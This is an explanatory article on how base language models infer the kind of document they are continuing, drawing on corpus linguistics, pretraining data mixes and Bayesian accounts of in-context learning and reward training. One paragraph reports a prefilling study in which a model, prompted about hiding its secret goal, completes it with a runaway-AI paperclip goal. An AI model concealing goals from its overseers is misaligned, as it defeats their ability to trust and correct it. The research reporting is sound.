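# How base language models infer what kind of document they are in, and what this means for post-training

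## What a base model is and what counts as a kind of document

A base model is a large language model that has been trained only to continue text. Developers train it on trillions of words of web pages, books, code and forum threads, in a stage called pretraining. Few people use base models. Chatbots run on tuned models, which have gone through a second stage, post-training, that makes them answer as an assistant would. A base model continues a recipe as a recipe and a court ruling as a court ruling, usually without a label for either. It has to infer the kind of document from the words so far, and that inference may affect what post-training can later bring out of the model.

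The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), a teaching page, shows the difference with two versions of a small model from the French company Mistral AI. In response to one prompt, "List three causes of World War I.", Ministral-3-8B-Base named no causes. Its output began with a notice that greta r, user 218157, had asked this on 20 November 2013 and that jill d had updated the page five minutes later, followed by a heading for one answer and the words "Add Yours". Ministral-3-8B-Instruct, the tuned version, treats prompts like this as requests and addresses the reader directly, using headings, bold type and numbered lists.

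The base model's output looks broken only to someone expecting a conversation. A seven-word instruction with no speaker or addressee appears in exam papers, worksheets and study guides, and it can be the title of a page on a homework-help site. The poster's name and the date come below such a title, before the answer. "Add Yours" was presumably a button whose label remained when software converted the page to plain text. The base model continued other prompts in the same set with textbook prose and lists of quiz questions.

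The example is weak evidence, though. The page's makers ran each prompt three times at temperature 0.1, at which a model nearly always picks its most probable next word, and they suspect that the homework page was copied verbatim from the training data. If they are right, the example doesn't show that the model can recognise homework pages in general. The two versions also received different inputs. The base model got the bare sentence, while the tuned model got it wrapped in chat markers, so training was not quite the "only difference" that the page describes.

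### Pretraining on unlabelled documents

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which has about 131,000 tokens in the Ministral family. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token more probable. The probability the model gives a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives each token in turn. To generate text, software picks the next token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text so far (the prefix), and runs the model again.

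This procedure doesn't refer to questions, answers or truth, but predicting well requires a lot of knowledge. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a worked solution of 347 × 28 requires knowing the method for long multiplication. Knowing the kind of document also improves prediction, because the word after "add" is likely to be an ingredient if the document is a recipe and a number if it is an arithmetic lesson.

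*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full pretraining data mix for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Of its 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens, 76.1% came from a general web crawl, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.9% from code, with mathematical web pages making up most of the rest. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied 0.04%. The web crawl includes forums, shops, sermons and song lyrics. Olmo's web text is English, but the Swiss model described in *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) was trained on 1,811 languages, so it must also infer the language from the prefix.

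The Olmo team stripped the HTML from its web pages and deleted most duplicates of long passages shared across pages, including headers and footers. This cleaning removes some of the clearest signs of what kind of page it was. The team then sorted the pages by topic (24 categories) and quality (20 grades), but not by format, to decide how often to sample from each group.

The borders between documents, by contrast, are usually marked. Training sequences have a fixed length (8,192 tokens for most of Olmo's pretraining), and the standard practice is to join documents end to end and cut the result into pieces of that length. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes two special tokens, one before each document and one after it, though some set-ups use only the end marker. The tokens show where the border is but give no information about the text on either side.

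Usually, a model predicts each token from everything earlier in the sequence, including unrelated documents, such as a Python script that comes before a sermon. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) calls this causal masking. Intra-document masking limits each prediction to earlier tokens of the same document. Olmo 3's training switches to it in the last stage of pretraining, when the sequences grow to 65,536 tokens. With either method, the first words of a new document give the model very little information about what kind of document it is.

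### Register, genre, text type and topic

Linguists have several terms for kinds of text. A register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use, such as news reporting or casual conversation, and is identified by how often certain linguistic features occur. The linguist Douglas Biber compares registers along dimensions, which are sets of features whose frequencies rise and fall together. A genre is a conventional kind of text that its users recognise and expect to follow a certain structure. A letter, for example, opens with a greeting and closes with a signature. A text type is a group of texts that share linguistic features, whatever their social purpose. A recipe and a software installation guide belong to different genres, but both consist largely of commands in sequence, so a grammatical analysis might well assign them to the same text type.

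In practice, people use the terms loosely. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) treat register and genre as near synonyms and note that computer scientists tend to say "genre". The scheme they use for web pages has nine main registers and 25 subregisters, and a page can belong to several of them or to none. The web collection they drew on holds roughly 695 billion tokens of informational description, 314 billion of discussion forums and 20 billion of lyrics and poems, so a base model trains on much more of some kinds of text than others.

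A document's kind is largely separate from its topic. The First World War can be the subject of a textbook chapter, a quiz, a song or a quarrel on a forum. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) labelled a 200-billion-token web corpus with 24 topics and 24 formats, where format means a page's "style, intent and venue". The normalised mutual information between the two sets of labels was about 0.10, on a scale where 0 means that knowing one label doesn't help in guessing the other and 1 means that each determines the other. Some pairs, such as documentation and software development, often occur together, but most combinations occur about as often as they would by chance.

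The same researchers also had an algorithm group the pages by the similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text. The groups followed topic (0.46) much more than format (0.13), so a general measure of similarity may put the war pages together even though one of them is a quiz. The topic and format labels are somewhat tidier than the web itself, because they come from classifiers trained to imitate a language model, and the researchers merged categories that such models had trouble telling apart, such as comment sections and forums. The labelling model could also use the page's web address, which a base model often lacks.

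### Form, source, author and situation

A good continuation depends on much more than genre, so "document type" here covers at least four things a model might infer: form, source, author and situation. On the homework page, the form is a titled question with user details, followed by answers. The source is a website where strangers reply, which affects how reliable the answer will be. The author of that answer is jill d, whose knowledge and spelling limit what can plausibly come next. The situation is an exchange in November 2013, so a reference to a book from 2020 would be out of place.

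Documents can match in one of these four respects and differ in another. A forged invoice, for example, has the same form as a real one. An essay by a historian and one by a bluffing pupil may share a layout and tone but differ in which claims are likely to follow, so a model could imitate the form perfectly and still be wrong about the author. An experiment that tests whether a model infers one of the four therefore does not show whether it infers the others.

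Marks and colleagues focus mainly on authors and characters. In one of their examples, a base model continues a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To write a sensible ending, the model must keep track of what each character wants and knows, and what sort of writer is telling the story. They use the term "personas" for the characters a model can simulate.

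Quality is the hardest of these to define, because it depends on who is judging. The Olmo team trained its quality classifier to favour text resembling explanatory answers and chatbot conversations, and the team repeated the highest-scoring web pages up to seven times. Text that reads like a helpful answer probably makes up a larger share of such a training mix than of the web as a whole.

### From base model to assistant

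Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model continues to predict tokens, but in example dialogues that show good responses. Preference training then makes the better of two candidate responses more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this using a second model trained to predict people's ratings, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the pairs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards instead rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. Developers combine these methods differently. Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Ministral 3*, made the Instruct model of the opening example with fine-tuning followed by an online form of DPO, in which the model writes two responses and a reward model ranks them. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, used fine-tuning, a second round of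 it on long texts, verifiable rewards and DPO, and gave the smaller of their two models a last stage based on a published charter of values. They also released checkpoints from during the process, so others can see what changed and when.

All these stages use a chat template to present a conversation as a single stretch of text. Fixed markers show where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end, and the model continues from the last marker. Presenting a conversation as text works on base models too. Marks and colleagues recall that researchers in 2021 got a rudimentary assistant out of a pretrained model by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. A transcript with a helpful assistant is a kind of document, and its most probable continuation is a helpful reply. In a tuned model, the template can also carry settings. For example, Apertus 1.5 has a flag that turns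 on step-by-step reasoning, which raises the smaller model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points without changing its weights.

In prefilling, the experimenter writes the first words of the assistant's response and the model continues from there. Marks and colleagues began the private reasoning of Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, with half a sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed it with "making paperclips", a standard goal of runaway AI in thought experiments. The researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged that goal, and they think the model drew on AI characters from its pretraining text. This is a single output, but it shows that a post-trained model can still complete a sentence it is given.

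The line between base and tuned models has blurred. The Ministral base models were trained to match the next-token probabilities of a larger model, and in a trial with the smallest of them, a post-trained teacher produced a stronger base model, especially in mathematics and code. Olmo 3's base model was midtrained on 100 billion tokens, about 6% of them instruction data and 8% worked-out reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues also tried leaving the chat template's special markers in the instruction data. The resulting base model produced the markers in its ordinary output, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. A template in ordinary words lowered the score only to 46.02. They ultimately separated the turns with blank lines. A current base model may therefore have been trained on a good deal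 of assistant-like text before post-training begins.

### Behaving as if, and representing

Researchers ask how well base models infer the kind of document they are in, and from which cues. They also ask whether post-training mostly selects among kinds of text that the model can already produce or builds something new. Marks and colleagues lean towards selection. In their account, a model learns many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is.

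In both questions, "infer" can mean two things. A model behaves as if it had inferred something when its output is consistent with it. A model represents something when its internal states carry information about it. Either can happen without the other. The homework page is evidence of behaviour only, since the model would produce the same output if it had memorised the text.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) documents the opposite case, in which a model's internal states contain information that its answers fail to use. Laubrock asked six base models and their tuned versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. He also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that work from a network's internal states. The probes separated the two classes well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training reduced the answers'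 sensitivity, a measure of how well a judge tells two classes apart regardless of any bias towards one answer, by 0.34 on average. Post-training helped on a different task, judging whether statements with and without "not" were true. Probes could identify which statements were true almost perfectly in every model, yet several base models gave answers that did not use this information, and their tuned versions corrected this.

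Laubrock concludes that post-training mainly changes how a model reads out what it represents. That fits the selection view fairly well, though his task asks for an explicit verdict, and a base model can continue a text in the right style without giving one. A successful probe also doesn't prove much by itself. Classifiers that only counted short runs of words could also tell the human texts from the AI ones, so the difference could be detected from the wording alone. To show that a model uses what a probe detects, researchers have to alter the internal state and see whether the output changes.

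## Corpus linguistics: the signals by which texts show their kind

A base model can infer a document's kind only if the text carries signs of it. Corpus linguists, who study language by counting features in large collections of texts, have spent decades identifying these signs. Their best-known method comes from Biber's *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988) and relies on ordinary grammatical features, such as pronouns, past tenses and passives.

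### Biber's multidimensional analysis

Biber began with a deliberately mixed collection of texts. According to *Dimensions of English*, a University of Bamberg teaching site, it included the LOB Corpus (about 500 texts from 15 genres), the London-Lund Corpus (87 spoken texts) and a set of personal and professional letters. He counted 67 features in each text and converted the counts to rates per 1,000 words so that he could compare long and short texts.

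Most of the features are grammatical, such as relative clauses. Some are lists of words, such as "private verbs" for thoughts and feelings (think, know, believe), and one is the word "because". Software now counts them. *Neurobiber* (2025), a neural tagger, scores about 0.97 out of 1 at finding stranded prepositions ("the box it came in") and split auxiliaries ("has often said").

Many of the 67 features rise and fall together from text to text. The next step, factor analysis, looks for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that would account for these correlations. Each feature's loading on a factor measures how closely the feature follows it. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) gives narrativity as an example. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns are both common in fiction and scarce in legal contracts, so the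 procedure puts them on the same factor, without needing labels for which texts are stories.

Biber then interpreted each factor. One had private verbs, contractions and the pronouns "I" and "you" at one end, and nouns, prepositions and long words at the other. People in conversation refer to themselves and each other, and have little time to pack information into noun phrases. Someone drafting a report has time to revise and may never mention the reader. Biber therefore called this factor "involved versus informational production". The Bamberg site lists seven such dimensions in the 1988 study, but most later work uses six because few features defined the seventh.

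| Dimension | Features typical of the first pole | Features typical of the second pole |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved / informational | private verbs, contractions, present tense, "I" and "you" | nouns, prepositions, long words, varied vocabulary |
| 2. Narrative / non-narrative | past tense, third-person pronouns, "had gone", verbs such as "said" | present tense, adjectives before nouns |
| 3. Situation-dependent / explicit reference | adverbs of time and place ("now", "upstairs") | relative clauses with "who" or "which", nouns made from verbs ("evacuation") |
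| 4. Overt persuasion / neutral exposition | "must", "should" and "will", infinitives, "if" clauses, verbs such as "urge" | few of these |
| 5. Abstract / non-abstract information | passives, linking words such as "therefore" | few of these |
| 6. Elaboration in real time / integrated information | "that" clauses ("I know that..."), "this" and "those" | few of these |

To score a text on a dimension, Biber expressed the rate of each feature as a number of standard deviations above or below the collection's average, then added the values for the features at one end of the dimension and subtracted those for the features at the other. For example, if "you" averages 10 uses per 1,000 words with a standard deviation of 14, a text with 38 uses per 1,000 words gets +2 from this feature on the first dimension. Because many features contribute, a chatty letter with no contractions can still score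 as involved.

The dimensions depend on the texts and the language. Milička and colleagues also use a Czech version of the method, which has 137 features and eight dimensions, including one that measures how much a text addresses its reader. Naming the factors also takes judgement, and in 2001 the linguist David Lee wrote that it remained to be seen whether stable and valid dimensions could be found. Milička and colleagues reply, in effect, that follow-up studies have supported Biber's dimensions and that they fit people's intuitions about genre. The dispute matters less for what a model could pick up, because the frequencies differ whether or not anyone has grouped and named the differences correctly.

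### Three openings on one topic

Take three invented openings of 24 words each, all about a smoke alarm:

- **News report:** "A faulty smoke alarm delayed the evacuation of a hotel in Leeds on Tuesday, fire officers said. Twelve guests were treated for smoke inhalation."
- **Forum post:** "I think my smoke alarm's broken because it keeps going off at night. Has anyone else had this? I don't know what to do."
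- **How-to page:** "Press the test button on the smoke alarm for five seconds. If you get no sound, open the cover and replace the old battery."

| Feature | News report | Forum post | How-to page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| Personal pronouns and possessives | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Prepositions | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Past-tense verbs | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Passives | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Private verbs | 0 | 2 | 0 |
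| Contractions | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| "If" clauses | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Imperatives | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The first dimension separates the forum post from the other two texts, because the post has few nouns, several pronouns, and verbs about the writer's own state of mind. The news report and the how-to page are both full of nouns, so that dimension hardly separates them. They differ in tense, as the news report has three past-tense verbs and the how-to page has none. The how-to page's "if" clause also moves it towards the persuasive end of the fourth dimension.

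Biber's list has no entry for imperatives or yes-or-no questions, which are probably the first things a reader would notice in the how-to page and the forum post. Twenty-four words are also far too few to give stable rates. The single passive in the news report works out to 42 per 1,000 words, a much higher rate than in a whole newspaper.

Over full texts, however, two measurements can be enough to identify the genre. Lijffijt and Nevalainen, in *A simple model for recognizing core genres in the BNC*, took about 1,400 British texts from four genres: conversation, fiction, broadsheet newspapers and academic prose. If-then rules using only the rates of nouns and pronouns classified 92.5% of them correctly. Always guessing academic prose, the largest group, would have been right about 35% of the time. Rules using average word length and variety of vocabulary did almost as well (91.6%), and neither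 measure requires grammatical analysis.

Some of the apparent mistakes were errors in the corpus, such as a law text on alcohol licensing that was labelled as fiction. The noun and pronoun rules also worked on an older corpus, though less well, with 83.5% correct across three genres. These genres are about as different as English texts get, so telling them apart is much easier than sorting web text by genre.

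### Registers on the open web

Nobody checks that web pages follow the conventions of their genre, and researchers long avoided this problem by testing their classifiers on hand-picked examples. In *Exploring the composition of the searchable web*, Biber, Egbert and Davies instead took a broad sample of pages and asked web users what kind of text each one was. Laippala, Rönnqvist and colleagues (2022) released the resulting 48,452-document Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE) in full in *Register identification from the unrestricted open Web*. The compilers found the pages in late 2012 by searching Google for common three-word sequences, so the corpus contains no recent AI-generated text. It also leaves out social media.

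CORE has eight main registers: narrative, informational description, opinion, informational persuasion, how-to, interactive discussion, spoken and lyrical. Below these are 47 subregisters, such as sports report, recipe and travel blog. The researchers added and merged categories during the labelling to fit what they found. Four people, recruited online, labelled each page independently. They first considered the situation the page came from, then chose a main register and, if possible, a subregister. A page received any label that at least two of them chose.

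The coders often disagreed. About a fifth of the pages labelled as informational description or opinion also received the label narrative. Training helps somewhat. In *ChatGPT*, by Kuzman, Mozetič and Ljubešić (2023), two annotators with a background in linguistics used detailed guidelines to sort Slovenian web pages into 24 genres. Their agreement was 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is above the usual minimum of 0.67 but below the 0.8 that counts as good. However, Skantsi and Laippala, in *Analyzing the unrestricted web*, say that well-trained annotators can reliably label a Finnish counterpart of CORE.

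Classifiers have improved a lot on CORE. In 2016 Biber and Egbert obtained a precision of 26.9% (the share of assigned labels that were right) and a recall of 28.6% (the share of true labels found). Laippala and colleagues reached 71% and 65%, for a combined score (F1) of 68%, with BERT, a language model from 2018 that they trained further on the labelled pages. The two studies assigned labels differently, so their scores are not exactly comparable. The newer F1 also fell to 58% when the researchers stopped counting the main register alongside each subregister, perhaps partly because the main registers are easier to get right.

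The classifier's performance varied widely between registers. It recognised sports reports, news and lyrical texts very well, but did poorly on technical reports and advertisements. Rare registers were generally harder because they had fewer training examples, though poems and television scripts were easy. Information blogs were common but hard to recognise. "Blog" describes how a text is published, and a blog can be written in almost any style. More labelled pages would probably not have helped much, because the score had stopped rising by the time the classifier had seen 70% of the training data.

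A system doesn't necessarily need thousands of labelled pages to identify a text's genre. Kuzman and colleagues found in early 2023 that ChatGPT, given only a list of nine genres and a short definition of genre, labelled 72 of 100 English web pages correctly. A classifier trained on about 1,700 labelled texts got 67 right. But ChatGPT was a tuned model and the researchers asked it directly, so the result is weak evidence of what a base model does when it continues a page.

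### Texts that belong to two registers

Most of BERT's errors on CORE involved hybrids, pages with labels from more than one register. A hybrid might be a fan's account of a football match that turns into an argument for sacking the manager. The classifier often gave such a page only one of its labels, or gave two labels to a page that had one.

Hybrids are hard to classify partly because there are so many combinations. When Laippala and colleagues treated each combination as its own category, they had 460 categories, many with few examples, and F1 dropped to 56%. Letting the classifier decide on each label separately worked better. The main registers also don't always group the most similar pages. Personal blogs and news articles both count as narrative, but a personal blog can resemble an opinion blog, which counts as opinion, more than it resembles a news article.

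Laippala and colleagues think it very unlikely that hybrids are only coders' mistakes, because the most frequent splits fell between particular pairs of registers, and linguistic studies found features of both registers in those pages. But their rule created a hybrid whenever two coders chose one label and two chose another, and they concede that some of these combinations may not be recurrent types. Some of the classifier's errors are therefore probably disagreements that people have too. *Register Variation on the Searchable Web* treats several hybrids as registers in their own right and applies Biber's method to them. Laippala and colleagues suggest going further by placing pages in a continuous space, where a page can be mostly narrative and slightly opinionated.

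### Grammar, words, punctuation and layout

The features Biber counted are spread throughout a text, and each occurrence is weak evidence of the text's kind. Linguists call these register markers and distinguish them from genre markers, which may appear only once, such as the date and the recipient's name at the top of a business letter. A reader or a model can learn from "Dear Ms Shah" immediately, but needs a fair amount of text to notice that passives are unusually frequent.

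Vocabulary is a strong but unreliable signal, because it also reflects the topic. "Smoke alarm" appears in all three openings above. Kuzman and colleagues say this is why keywords alone can't settle a text's genre, and that some texts carry no clear signal of any genre. *Exploring the role of lexis and grammar* compared sets of features on web registers and found that classifiers were more stable when the features included grammar. Many of the sets that had scored best earlier were less stable. The relative importance of words and grammar also varied along a continuum from register to register.

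Biber's list doesn't include punctuation or layout, although *Neurobiber* does count exclamation marks. Laippala and colleagues cite studies in which structural information from the web page, including the repeated text around the main content, sometimes improved classification. Cleaning pretraining data is more likely to remove these clues than to remove titles, dates and numbered steps.

Liu (2019), in *Beyond The Wall Street Journal*, studied signals that work between sentences, marking whatever showed how passages related to each other, such as by cause, contrast or preparation for what follows. The 12 documents were drawn from academic articles, how-to guides, interviews and news stories. Connecting words such as "but" and "because" made up only 16% of the 1,263 signals. Repeated and related words were much more common. Some signals belonged to one genre, such as the words "Tips", "Steps"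 and "Warnings" in how-to guides. Others came from layout, such as alternating questions and answers in an interview, which Liu could rarely tie to particular words.

Layouts typical of a genre accounted for 2.4% of the signals, and titles, dates and attributions for 1.9%. These shares probably understate how useful such features are for recognising a document, since a heading that reads "Warnings" rules out most other genres. With so few documents, it is hard to separate the features of a genre from those of a text's subject. For example, "NASA" was among the signals because one of the texts was about it.

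### How much text it takes

People need very little text to recognize its genre when the choices are few and broad. McCarthy, Briner and colleagues (2008), in *Are Three Words All We Need?*, showed 22 readers 210 sentences, one word at a time. After each word, the readers chose narrative, history or science, or said they didn't know. They settled on an answer after 3.4 words on average, with F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.77 depending on the genre. When a sentence gave no early clue, further words didn't make the answers more accurate.

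Topic helped the readers, however. They needed an average of only 1.2 words to identify the genre of a sentence that began "Chemical weathering processes", and "chemical" reveals the subject more than the genre. Grammar was informative too. Among the first three words of the sentences, past-tense verbs made up 177 per 1,000 words in narrative, 68 in history and 13 in science. This rate separated the genres better than any other feature the researchers measured.

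With more genres to choose from, people need more text. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2024), 12 annotators sorted passages into 11 genres, with three people judging each passage. The majority was right for 67.7% of single sentences and 81.1% of five-sentence passages. Agreement between individuals rose from 0.53 to 0.66 on Fleiss' kappa, another scale on which 1 is perfect. In a typical mistake, all three annotators took the sentence "Is that all that's left?" for conversation, but it came from fiction, which also contains dialogue. Academic articles, biographies and textbooks remained hard to tell apart even with five sentences.

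Identifying a text's kind from simple counts takes a longer passage than people need. When Lijffijt and Nevalainen gave their model only the first 50 words of each text, its accuracy using noun and pronoun counts fell from 92.5% to 61.8%.

The beginning of a document seems to be the most useful part for identifying its kind. BERT can read only 512 tokens at a time, about 330 words of CORE, so Laippala and colleagues tested it on different parts of each page. Training on the opening gave the best results, and a classifier trained on openings lost almost ten points when tested on later passages. Combining predictions from the whole page produced an F1 of 66.6%, no better than the opening alone. The coders may also have judged long pages mainly by their first paragraphs, which would exaggerate the effect.

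Texts also change as they go on. Milička and colleagues split texts from a corpus of contemporary British English into the first 500 words and the rest. On Biber's first dimension, the rest scored 1.5 points lower on average, which means it was more informational. A base model that simply repeated the style of the prefix would therefore slightly misrepresent how such documents develop.

### Genre against author

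Small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but" are a classic tool for identifying authors, because people use them constantly and mostly without thinking. Their frequencies also vary with genre, sometimes more than with author. *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a 1996 pilot study in which the two strongest patterns in the frequencies of common words mainly reflected register, and differences between authors appeared only in the third. One writer's literary criticism looked unlike his own crime fiction, while crime fiction by different writers looked alike.

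A more controlled comparison comes from 21 American students who each wrote in six genres on six topics. A classifier trained on the students' work on five topics identified the author of work on the sixth 94% of the time. When it was trained on five genres and tested on the sixth, accuracy was 82%. Changing the genre therefore lowered accuracy more than changing the topic did, though 82% is still far above the 5% expected from guessing. Personal writing habits clearly persist across genres, at least in this small sample of students writing set assignments.

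The linguist Jack Grieve has argued that much of what looks like an author's style is a matter of register. He compared two columnists at the same newspaper and found that much of the difference in their use of function words came from one tending to tell stories about past events and the other tending to explain. Wang leaves the question open. Following the same writers across several registers would help answer it.

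Identifying an author usually takes more text than identifying a register. One study that Wang cites put the minimum for reliable attribution at about 5,000 words for English novels. Deciding only whether two texts have the same author is easier and takes less text, and a German benchmark reported an F1 of 0.78 on this task from 25 words. This suggests that a base model can usually infer an ordinary document's genre from the opening, well before it can infer much about who wrote it, unless the author is named.

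### From signals in a text to use by a model

These studies show that a text contains information about its kind, often within the first few hundred words, but not that a base model uses it. Laippala and colleagues trained their classifier specifically to identify a page's kind, using about 34,000 labelled pages, but a base model learns a signal only as far as it helps to predict the next token. For example, the rate of passives over a whole article may help very little once the headline is in the context.

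Researchers have since applied the same tools to language models. Myntti and colleagues trained models on single registers, others have trained probes on CORE's labels, and Milička and colleagues scored model-written text on Biber's dimensions. An experimenter can test whether a model relies on a particular signal by changing only that signal. For example, they can change "Press the test button" to "I pressed the test button" and see whether the model still continues with instructions.

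## Theory: inferring the document as updating probabilities

Bayes' rule specifies how much each signal in a text should change a reader's estimate of what kind of document it is. If a text opens with "Press the test button", the reader should raise the probability that it is a how-to page by an amount that depends on how often such openings occur in how-to pages and how often they occur elsewhere. Many researchers have used the rule to describe how a base model handles its prefix, and some have also applied it to post-training.

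### A mixture of document types

Suppose that every document has exactly one type, z. The probability of the next token is the sum, over all types, of the probability of that token together with that type. Each term in the sum splits into two factors:

p(next | prefix) = Σ p(next | prefix, z) × p(z | prefix), summed over all z

Here p(next | prefix, z) is the probability of the token in documents of type z that begin with this prefix, and p(z | prefix) is the probability that the document is of type z. Bayes' rule supplies the latter:

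p(z | prefix) = p(prefix | z) × p(z) / p(prefix)

The prior, p(z), is the type's share of all documents. The likelihood, p(prefix | z), is the probability that a document of that type begins with these words. The result, p(z | prefix), is the posterior.

Take the prefix "What is the capital of France?" and three possible types, with invented numbers:

| Document type | Prior | Likelihood of the question | Posterior | Likelihood of "A:" next | Posterior after "A:" |
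|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz list | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Question-and-answer page | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Story | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |

Multiplying each prior by the likelihood of the question gives 0.01, 0.006 and 0.0002, and dividing these by their sum gives the posteriors. The question nearly rules out the story but doesn't distinguish between the other two types, because it is equally common in both. A quiz list remains the best guess, so the most probable continuation is another question. This may be why base models sometimes respond to a question with more questions.

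Adding "A:" makes a question-and-answer page much more likely relative to a quiz list, because "A:" is 80 times as probable on such a page. Suppose "Paris" comes next with probability 0.9 on a question-and-answer page, 0.5 in a story and 0.25 in a quiz list, where "A:" may introduce the first of four options. The mixture then gives "Paris" a probability of about 0.89.

Many weak cues can together be strong evidence for one type of document. Twenty cues that each favour one type by 1.2 to 1 together favour it by about 38 to 1, if they are independent within each type. But real cues overlap, and a model that treated them as independent would become too confident. For example, a forum post with many contractions probably has many pronouns too.

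The mixture formula holds for any way of sorting documents, including a useless one such as whether the hundredth letter is a vowel. A model that matched its training data perfectly would satisfy the formula even if no part of the network computed p(z | prefix). To make the theory testable, researchers have to add claims about which document types a model distinguishes and how quickly it settles on one.

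### In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed such a theory. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" on separate lines, the base model GPT-3 ranks "Polish" first, though nobody trained it on this exercise.

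According to the researchers, pretraining teaches the model to infer a hidden "concept" that runs through a whole document. One such concept is the Wikipedia biography, which typically goes from name to nationality to occupation. The examples in the prompt all go from name to nationality, so they are evidence for that concept, and the model continues the prompt to fit it.

Xie and colleagues proved that this can work in a simple setting, where each document has one concept and comes from a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes step by step and emits a token each time. The concept sets the probabilities of moving between states. They also assumed that the language model fits its pretraining data exactly, that the prompt's concept occurs in those data, and that the separator between examples doesn't strongly favour a wrong concept.

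The proof compares how probable the examples are under each wrong concept with how probable they are under the right one. If each example favours the right concept by a factor of 1.65, ten examples favour it by a factor of about 150. The weight on wrong concepts therefore shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. However, the joins between examples are misleading, because a biography doesn't go from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The theorem requires the evidence within each example to outweigh the error that the joins introduce, and longer examples make this easier. When this condition holds, the model's top answer approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows without limit.

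The researchers then trained small networks on GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, but not when the pretraining data had only one concept or when the transitions between states were random. In-context learning also failed when the prompts followed concepts absent from pretraining, so in this setting the models could use examples to identify a concept they had already learned, but not to learn a new one.

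The theory doesn't explain some of the results. An LSTM, an older kind of network, reached 96% accuracy on one version of the data, while the largest transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, reached 85%. The LSTM predicted the pretraining text slightly less well, so a theory based only on the text's probabilities doesn't explain its advantage. Reordering the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, lists later studies that relax the theory's assumptions, but generalizing from data with five concepts to web text is still a large step.

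### Reward training with a penalty

A similar calculation describes an idealised form of post-training. If reward were all that mattered, the best strategy would be to give all probability to the single highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, so that training maximises

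average reward − (1/β) × KL(tuned ‖ base)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. A larger β means a weaker penalty.

The best tuned model follows in a few steps. For a prompt x and response y, the divergence is the average of log(tuned/base) over the tuned model's responses. Multiplying the whole objective by β doesn't move its maximum, and gives the average of βr − log(tuned/base), where r is the reward. Now define a target distribution, base × exp(βr) / Z, in which Z is the total that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The objective then equals log Z − KL(tuned ‖ target). Training can't change Z, so the maximum comes when the divergence is zero and the tuned model equals the target:

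tuned(y | x) = base(y | x) × exp(βr(x, y)) / Z(x)

This has the form of Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the likelihood, and the tuned model is the posterior. (Korbak and colleagues use β for the strength of the penalty, so they write r/β where this formula has βr.) Direct preference optimisation aims at the same optimum.

With β = 3, a reward of 1 multiplies a response's weight by about 20. If all other responses score 0, a response with a base probability of 0.37 rises to about 0.92. This is the table's figure for the question-and-answer page. Rewarding that kind of continuation has the same effect as a cue that favours it by 20 to 1. A response with a base probability of 0.000001 rises to only 0.00002, or one in 50,000.

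With a much weaker penalty (β = 14), the one-in-a-million response would reach a probability of about 0.55. In practice, though, reinforcement learning usually scores responses that the model has produced, so a response that appears once in a million attempts may never be rewarded.

Weak penalties also exaggerate small differences. If two responses start out equally probable and have rewards of 0.55 and 0.45, perhaps because annotators were almost evenly split, the favoured response gets 57% of the probability at β = 3 and more than 99% at β = 50. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out this amplification in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. They also found in experiments that one-sided training makes models harder to steer towards the opposing view.

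The formula describes where training would end if it worked perfectly. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why, in real training, reward grows roughly with the square root of the divergence from the original model. The network may also be unable to represent the ideal posterior.

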